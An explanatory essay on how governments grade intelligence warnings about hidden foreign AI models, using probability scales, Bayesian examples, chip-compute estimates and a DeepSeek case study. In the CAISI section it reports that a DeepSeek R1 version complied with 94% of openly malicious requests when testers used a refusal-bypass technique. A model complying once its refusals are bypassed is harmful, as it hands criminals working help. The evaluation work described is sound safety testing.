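# How governments should weigh intelligence warnings about undisclosed foreign AI models

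## What a warning about a hidden AI model claims and how it is graded

An undisclosed AI model is one whose developer has not made its existence or real abilities public. A government usually hears about such a model abroad from an intelligence agency, which has pieced the claim together from purchases, hiring, intercepted messages or informants. Officials must decide how far to believe the warning even though no outsider has run the model and the developer is free to hide, exaggerate or keep quiet.

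Undisclosed models differ from withheld models, which a developer has announced but made available to few or no outsiders. Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic kept from general release in the spring of 2026, is a withheld model. Open-weight models are the easiest to examine because the developer publishes their weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and test the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu release models this way, so outsiders know a fair amount about their published models but very little about those they have kept private.

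### The warnings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected frontier models, the most capable at any given time, to exceed what industry was planning for and to transform attack and defence in computer security. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged company boards to take systems offline where possible, patch faster, retire unsupported software and rehearse for breaches. They named no country, company or model and gave no probability for their forecast.

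Journalists read this in different ways. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the agencies to mean that hacking abilities already present in known American models would soon be broadly available. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, unnamed officials said that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American ones, and faster, than the agencies had expected. Neither explanation requires a secret model, and what happened next involved one that anyone could download. According to a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November with the House's select committee on China, an American developer found in September, about three months after the warning, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits by itself, at a level comparable to an early version of Mythos.

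The suspicion that China has something better in reserve came mostly from individual experts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He was arguing against complacency and pointed to no particular model. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec was more careful. He told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that China runs models that are not public, so the true gap with the United States "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. He gave no reason to expect a Chinese lead, but he did identify a real weakness in the usual estimates. Those estimates put the best open Chinese models three to seven months behind the American frontier, but they compare only public models. By contrast, Pukar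 Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data that a competitive frontier model requires.

Official documents are less specific than the experts. In March, Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The previous December, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's report on the Chinese military described continued investment in AI for drones and surveillance. The House committees investigated for seven months and received classified briefings, but their published findings concern Chinese models that American companies already use. As of early December 2026, no public official finding has come to light that names a specific secret foreign model and describes what it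 can do. Classified findings may exist, since the House report has a classified annex.

China's government has issued a similar warning about American models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Their developers had announced both models. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

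### Five claims in one sentence

A sentence such as "a foreign state has a dangerous secret AI model" contains at least five claims, and an agency may have good evidence for one and almost none for another:

1. A project exists.
2. The project has trained a model.
3. The model has a given dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help.
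4. The state controls the model.
5. The state, or somebody else, will use it.

Evidence that a project exists is the easiest to collect. Most of it comes from observing what an organisation does, such as buying chips, hiring specialists, copying a rival, delaying a release or falling silent. The investment that the Pentagon described, for example, shows that Beijing wants military AI, but not whether any given laboratory has finished a model.

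To judge whether a project has led to a trained model, analysts often estimate training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, a company that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the company may have used the chips to serve customers, split them among twenty small experiments, or lost a long run to a fault. Analysts can therefore use a chip count to estimate the most compute one training run could have used, but not to establish that the run took place.

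A large training run does not establish that a model has a particular ability. Distillation makes ability even harder to infer from computing power. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, described it as capturing a model's outputs and working out its reasoning in order to train a different model. A company that distils can reach a given level with less computing power than an outsider would assume, so its chip count may understate its capabilities. But a company may also distil because its own research is behind, so an analyst who sees only the copying cannot tell whether the laboratory is strong or weak.

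A tested capability is something a model has done when set the task by someone able to run it. Two government bodies specialise in such tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Still, a tester who watches a model break into a practice network has direct evidence of its capability, which purchase records cannot provide.

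State control is a separate matter. Perez pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent work under heavy government oversight and have legal obligations to the state. This is good evidence that Beijing could demand a model from them, but not that it has done so or knows what to ask for. Chinese models can also cause harm without state control. The think tank CNAS (2026) distinguished cases in which the Chinese Communist Party uses AI systems directly from those in which Chinese systems simply spread and create dependence and security holes, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House report gives an example of the harm a public model can do. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A willing attacker with a downloadable model could carry out such an attack without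 an order from any government.

How a model is used depends on the intentions and organisation of the people who hold it. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to rely on them. Armed forces can take years to do this. Analysts could test a model perfectly and still learn almost nothing about how its holders plan to use it.

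### Likelihood and confidence

Agencies grade such claims with a fixed vocabulary. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Both scales have seven steps. British Defence Intelligence developed a first version of the yardstick in the early 2000s, and the UK government has since used such language in public assessments of the war in Ukraine.

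| US term (ODNI) | US range | British term (UK government) | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
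| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones, so a British analyst whose estimate is 38% has to adjust it slightly to find a matching term. "Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, since it means slightly less than an even chance. Experts have used "quite possible" and "may" when discussing China's hidden models, but neither list contains these terms. The British guidance gives "might" as an example of a word that implies a judgment without making clear what the judgment is.

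Likelihood is how probable a judgment is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind it is. Two judgments can be equally likely but rest on very different evidence. For example, a coin tossed ten thousand times and a coin never tossed may both deserve 50% for heads, but a few new tosses could change the second estimate a great deal and would hardly change the first. The UK government rates confidence high, moderate or low based on the information and its sources, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Analysts also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it. ODNI's directive bases confidence on the quantity and quality of sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic, but it does not define the individual levels.

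ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise, a minister who reads "we assess with high confidence that the company is unlikely to have such a model" may remember "high" and forget "unlikely". A clearer warning would read: "The company has probably trained a model larger than any it has released. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on chip purchases and one informant." Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent, since thin evidence should both lower confidence and move the estimate away from the extremes. It would therefore be odd to call a judgment "almost certain" while reporting low confidence in it.

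Both governments ask analysts to mark their assumptions as well. Under the American directive, analysts must state an assumption openly when their argument depends on it and explain what follows if it proves wrong. The UK government's common analytical standards contain a similar rule. A warning about a hidden AI model often depends on an assumption such as "a company with nothing to hide would have released by now", which readers can challenge once it is written down.

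Analysts may not follow the percentages closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. The analyst proposed four broad bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Broader bands would be easier to use but less informative in the cases at issue here, because a wide bottom band would put a 2% danger and an 18% danger under the same word.

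The scales can also be used to estimate the probability of a warning that combines several claims. The probability that all five claims in the list above are true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. If an analyst judges each of the five "likely" on the American scale, which means 55% to 80%, the product is between 5% and 33%, so the five together can be very unlikely. The warning may still matter to a government if some of the claims are false, because a model that leaks, or that a company releases, can do damage without any state controlling it.

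### How evidence should change a judgment

Bayes' rule states how far a new piece of evidence ought to move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

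The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence, however alarming, neither supports the claim nor counts against it.

Suppose a warning claims that a foreign company has a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, and the starting probability that the claim is true, the prior, is 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The company then delays a release. If companies delay in 60% of the cases where such a claim is true and in 30% of those where it is false, the ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9 and the probability rises to 18%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 such warnings, 10 are true and 90 are false. A delay follows 6 of the true ones and 27 of the false ones, so 6 of the 33 warnings with a delay are true,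 which is 18%. Both 10% and 18% are "very unlikely" on the American scale, so the claim keeps the same grade after the delay.

Suppose somebody tests the model and it passes. A capable model passes 90% of the time, and an incapable one passes 2% of the time, through a badly built test or a lucky run. The likelihood ratio is 45, so the odds that the model is capable rise from 1:9 to 45:9, which is a probability of 83%.

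| Evidence | Seen if true | Seen if false | Ratio | Probability, from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Delay and silence, wrongly treated as independent | – | – | 4 | 31% |
| Passed test | 90% | 2% | 45 | 83% |

Most of the difference in strength between the delay and the test as evidence comes from the false cases. Going from 60% to 90% in the true cases makes the evidence only one and a half times stronger, while going from 30% to 2% in the false cases makes it fifteen times stronger. Companies delay releases for many ordinary reasons, but a model without the ability seldom produces a working exploit. To judge how strongly a company's conduct supports a warning, an analyst should therefore focus mostly on how often innocent companies do the same.

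How much a delay raises the probability of a hidden model can change over time. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a shift in Chinese regulation of open-weight models might be imminent, and the House Homeland Security Committee noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If such rules led half of the companies with nothing to hide to delay, the ratio in the example would fall from 2 to 1.2, and a delay would raise the probability only to 12%.

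Tests are also far better at ruling out a suspicion. A failed test would lower the 10% to about 1%, while a release on schedule would lower it only to 6%. But an agency cannot test a model it does not have. To get evidence with a ratio anywhere near 45, it would have to obtain the weights, gain access to the running system, or identify the model's work in a real attack.

Without that, analysts tend to collect behavioural signs, and a common error is to count linked signs as independent evidence. Suppose the company that delayed its release has also stopped publishing research. If an analyst gives the silence a ratio of 2 as well and multiplies, the combined ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 31%. But a company that postpones a launch will usually postpone the related papers too, whether or not the model is dangerous. Once the analyst knows of the delay, the silence has a ratio close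 to 1 and the probability should stay near 18%. If the link is looser, so that silence follows delay in 80% of true cases and 60% of false ones, the probability should be 23%. Five linked signs, each counted as a separate ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 10% to 78%, which an American analyst would call "likely", even though they all stem from one postponed launch.

Circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but come from one source, has the same effect. In a harmless example, both of the June Axios articles include Stamos's remark about hidden Chinese models, and a reader who counted the articles as two experts would be counting one person twice. The repetition is much harder to see when a secret informant's reports reach three allied agencies under three code names.

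The prior is the hardest part to estimate. Ideally it would be a base rate, the share of earlier claims of the same kind that proved true. Nobody has a base rate for secret AI models, because the claims are few and recent and almost none has been settled. The two chairmen who introduced the House Homeland Security Committee's report offered two precedents. Congress heard in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei endangered American networks, but carriers kept buying it, and removing it later required a $5 billion programme. The case of DJI's drones was similar. In both cases, they argued, the warning came early and the response far too late. These are fair examples of the harm that ignoring a warning can do, but they don't help set a prior, because the chairmen picked two warnings they considered right, and a base rate must also count the warnings that were wrong.

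The choice of prior matters a good deal. A prior of 1% rises to 2% given the delayed release and to 31% given the passed test. A prior of 30% rises to 46% and 95%. An analyst who can't say which prior is nearer the truth should report low confidence in the 18%. A confidence rating is perhaps most useful when it measures how much the estimate would change if the inputs were different.

### False alarms and missed threats

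An agency can raise a false alarm, which is a warning of something that does not exist, or miss a threat, which is a real danger that the agency did not see or that nobody believed. With the same evidence, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it warns when it judges a hidden model 18% likely to exist, most of those warnings will be wrong, but if it waits until the likelihood reaches 83%, it will often say nothing about a model that turns out to be real.

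*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) drew on 379 declassified US intelligence estimates and argued that agencies handle uncertainty badly because they try to eliminate it when they should describe it. It also criticized the popular idea of judging analysts by a batting average. Suppose an analyst earns as many points as the probability she gave to whatever happens, and that in 2012 she believed Syria's president had a 60% chance of surviving the year in office. If she simply predicts that he will stay, her expected score is 0.6. If she honestly reports 60% and 40%, her expected score falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Under such a rule, an analyst who sees an 18% chance that a hidden AI model exists does best to report that there isn't one.

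Friedman and Zeckhauser called this mistake consequence neglect, which means focusing on how probable something is and overlooking how much harm it would do. They paired it with probability neglect, in which people focus on the scale of a possible disaster and overlook how likely it is. Public discussion of secret Chinese models tends towards probability neglect, because it vividly describes what such a model might do but rarely gives a probability. An official who reads "very unlikely" in a classified assessment and moves on without considering the possible harm is showing consequence neglect. Friedman and Zeckhauser advised stating the likelihood and the consequences separately, then considering them together.

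## DeepSeek, 2025–2026: estimates of hidden chips compared with tests of its models

Outsiders have judged DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, by estimating how many chips it owns and by testing its models. The company grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023.

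### The surprise of January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It came close to o1, which the American company OpenAI had announced the previous September. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, had said at the World Economic Forum that month that the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models" (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs*, 2025). American technology shares then had one of their worst days in recent memory. Meta's chief executive reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out what DeepSeek had done (McKenna, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, 2025). The Trump administration seemed as surprised as the investors (Meyer, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI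 service DeepSeek*, 2025).

Executives and officials who were surprised by DeepSeek in January 2025 had missed public evidence. In December 2024 the company had published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report on the training. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that V3 scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models, and that people had thought this level of performance required a cluster of about 16,000 chips. Patel and colleagues had been writing about DeepSeek for months.

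Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said that month that his company's tests had confirmed R1 could compete with the best American models. He also said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Anyone could download R1 and test its performance, but Reuters was still unable to verify the claim about the chips five months later.

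### The figures DeepSeek published

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, giving it the computing power of an H100 but slower links between chips. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This sum covers only V3, though many people took it for the price of R1, and DeepSeek's paper excluded the cost of earlier research and trial runs. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by McKenna, argued that a lab could do a $6 million run of this quality only if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A lab can invest heavily and still do a cheap final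 run, so evidence of the earlier investment doesn't show that DeepSeek lied about the run.

Outsiders can check part of the arithmetic. Because V3's weights are public, anyone can confirm that it has 671 billion of them and uses about 37 billion for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in use for every token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens:

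$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The reported hours fit this total. DeepSeek's engineers later published a measured speed for the cluster of 272.8 billion tokens a day (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, which leaves about 0.12 million hours for the later stages of training. These numbers all come from DeepSeek, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to reach a similar estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

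Some of the suspicion came from a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculated that this takes 2,448 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for V3. V3's published design therefore accounts for most of the gap without hidden chips.

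The amount of training text is harder to check. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, it would have needed about twice as many chip-hours, but nobody could measure the difference directly from the model's weights.

Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the House science committee, warned against reading too much into the efficiency gains. He saw some merit in the view that DeepSeek showed the limits of American export controls, but rejected the conclusion that high-performance AI no longer requires huge numbers of advanced chips.

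### Where the figure of 50,000 chips came from

"My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," Wang told the broadcaster CNBC, adding that the company could not talk about them because of the export controls. He offered no evidence for the number in the remarks that McKenna quoted. Elon Musk, who runs the rival AI company xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, a widely seen reply that contained no new information.

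A few days later, Patel and colleagues published a more detailed estimate. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. Their estimate included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus orders for many more H20s. They valued the servers at about $1.6 billion and the operating costs at $944 million. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in more than one place and used them for trading, serving customers, research and training.

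Patel and colleagues used their firm's model of the chip market, which it sells to clients. They also mentioned job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips. These are behavioural evidence that DeepSeek had more than 2,048 chips, though a recruiter has reason to exaggerate and 10,000 of the chips could be the old A100s.

They stressed that 50,000 Hopper chips are "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Wang may have heard an estimate for the whole Hopper family and repeated it as a count of H100s. That would make the two figures an example of circular reporting, but no public evidence establishes where Wang got his number.

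DeepSeek described a much smaller stock. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had acknowledged 10,000 A100s, obtained before the controls, and had mentioned training V3 on H800s. Its chief executive had complained that chip bans, not a lack of money, were holding it back. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over 2,000. Both a company short of chips and one hiding smuggled chips would make such statements, so they are weak evidence for either possibility.

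Nvidia also defended DeepSeek. In January it said DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. In June it said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia knows more than most about where its chips go, but it had a commercial interest in preventing tighter rules.

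### Shell companies, military work and Blackwell chips

Over the following year, anonymous American officials made more serious accusations. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export controls. NDTV's headline, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, presented the evasion as fact, but the official had declined to say whether the attempt succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it acquired after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Their account is compatible with Patel's estimate of 10,000 and contradicts Wang and Nvidia.

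The same official said DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and sharing user data with the surveillance authorities. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, which Reuters could not verify. A mention in such records may mean only that a military office wanted to run a free DeepSeek model, although the official said the support went beyond this. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about chips or privacy. Even if the charge of military support is correct, it is not evidence of how capable an unreleased model is.

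The next allegations came in December 2025, when the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized the report, which alleged that intermediaries installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, let the server companies' inspectors see them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it.

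In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and had probably also relied on distillation from American models. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, the Deccan Herald reported.

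The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of which chips it had used. This makes the claim hard to disprove, because the model would have no traces of Blackwells whether DeepSeek never used them or used them and removed the signs. Finding no traces would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

That month DeepSeek also withheld the new model from Nvidia and AMD before release. Reuters could not determine why. DeepSeek may have wanted to conceal the Blackwells, but Ben Bajarin, a technology consultant quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, thought the decision was more likely part of a Chinese effort to put American hardware at a disadvantage.

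Evidence that Chinese companies in general obtain restricted chips grew much stronger during 2026. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) described official concern that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. In September, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered an investigation into sales to China worth billions of dollars. In November, researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026). Such traces would be good evidence of which chips a developer used, but not of where the chips were, since a Chinese company may have used a data centre abroad.

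Nvidia also changed its position. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recorded. His testimony makes all claims of chip smuggling more plausible, including those about DeepSeek. But it does not confirm a particular number of chips, a shell company or the cluster in Inner Mongolia, and the public evidence for those still comes from anonymous officials and sources.

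### What 50,000 chips could do

Suppose Wang was right. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 to 432 trillion useful operations per second on each H800, depending on how they counted, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a fair round figure. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds:

$$50{,}000\times(4\times10^{14})\times(8.64\times10^{6})\approx1.7\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 50 times the training compute of V3. Such a cluster could repeat V3's training in about two days.

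The result depends heavily on which chips DeepSeek has. An H20 does about a seventh as many operations per second as an H100. If Patel and colleagues were right about the 20,000 faster chips and the other 30,000 were all H20s, the same number of chips would provide half as much computing power.

| Chips running for 100 days | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, the cluster DeepSeek reported | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
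| 20,000 H800s and H100s | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| The same 20,000 plus 30,000 H20s | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 50,000 H100s | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 52 |

Each row gives an upper limit, which DeepSeek could reach only by putting every chip into one training run, including those that High-Flyer uses for trading, and linking machines in different places into one cluster. If it used a quarter of the 50,000 H100s for one run, the multiple would fall from 52 to 13.

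More compute generally produces a better model, and the gain can be roughly converted into years of better methods. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year as methods improve, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it falls tenfold. At those rates, 50 times the compute is worth between 1.7 and 2.8 years of better methods. If DeepSeek had put all 50,000 H100s into one run in 2025 and released the result, testers should have noticed a very large jump in ability.

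### China's total computing power

Irene Zhang wrote in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) that no one had high-confidence estimates of China's total AI compute, despite serious research, some of it by her colleagues. Satellite images show data centres, but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

Suppose a photograph shows a building with room for 70,000 chips. If they are H100s and a developer uses 90% of them for training, the building supplies about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If they are H20s and only 30% are used for training, it supplies about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The two figures differ by a factor of 21, but the photograph would look the same in both cases. Analysts who multiply floor space by an assumed chip density are inferring chip numbers from capacity, much as Cold War analysts estimated missile numbers from factories.

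Images of China also miss any computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. As of June 2025, according to Reuters, a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips lawfully by renting them in a data centre in another country. A developer also may not need one large building. Clark's *Import AI 398* describes a Google DeepMind method for training a model across several sites, which cut the data sent between them about a hundredfold. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion weights this way, far smaller than V3, and only simulated larger ones.

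Instruments on the chips can reveal much more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) described a test of whether researchers could detect undeclared work by clamping a probe to a single Nvidia chip's power supply and recording the current for 23.4 hours. The paper cited earlier research that used current measurements to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy. But this method requires physical access to the hardware, which a foreign intelligence agency usually doesn't have.

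Zhang concluded that a developer could quite easily hide a model among the many companies now training and running AI systems. She thought staff might be harder to hide than chips, because China has a small, close-knit group of star researchers. She and three colleagues also each estimated the probability that Beijing would keep China's first Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries, giving 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. They had been debating the same evidence for weeks or months, so the spread suggests that the evidence does little to settle the question.

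### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models

CAISI, the American testing body, had a much easier task, because it could run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own machines. Its first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

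CAISI also found that the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These results do not measure capability, but they affect how dangerous a model is, since a moderately capable model that complies with criminals' requests may do more harm than a more capable one that refuses.

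In tests, DeepSeek's best public model in September 2025 was behind the American frontier, so the company probably had not used 50,000 H100s in a single training run and released the resulting model. It may have had far fewer chips, spread them over research and customers, or kept a stronger model unreleased, and the scores can't show which.

In April 2026 DeepSeek previewed V4, and CAISI tested the larger version, V4 Pro, the same month. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

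| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
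| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall rating | all of the above | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To get the overall rating, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sit different papers. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results under this formula for the probability that the model solves the task:

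$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The lag is the number of months between American models reaching V4's level and V4's release. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

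### How far to trust the eight months

V4 looked much stronger in DeepSeek's own results, which put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore accounts for around six months of the estimated lag. Random error matters much less, because the 28-point margin of error that CAISI reported for V4 amounts to about two weeks of progress at the American frontier. That frontier rose by roughly 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month.

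CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, so a reader may suspect that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, encouraged this suspicion by announcing that the first evaluation showed "American AI dominates". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that CAISI itself had called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known "methodological limitations".

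CAISI gave a partial answer in its V4 report. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. It also published a result in DeepSeek's favour. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than a comparable American one.

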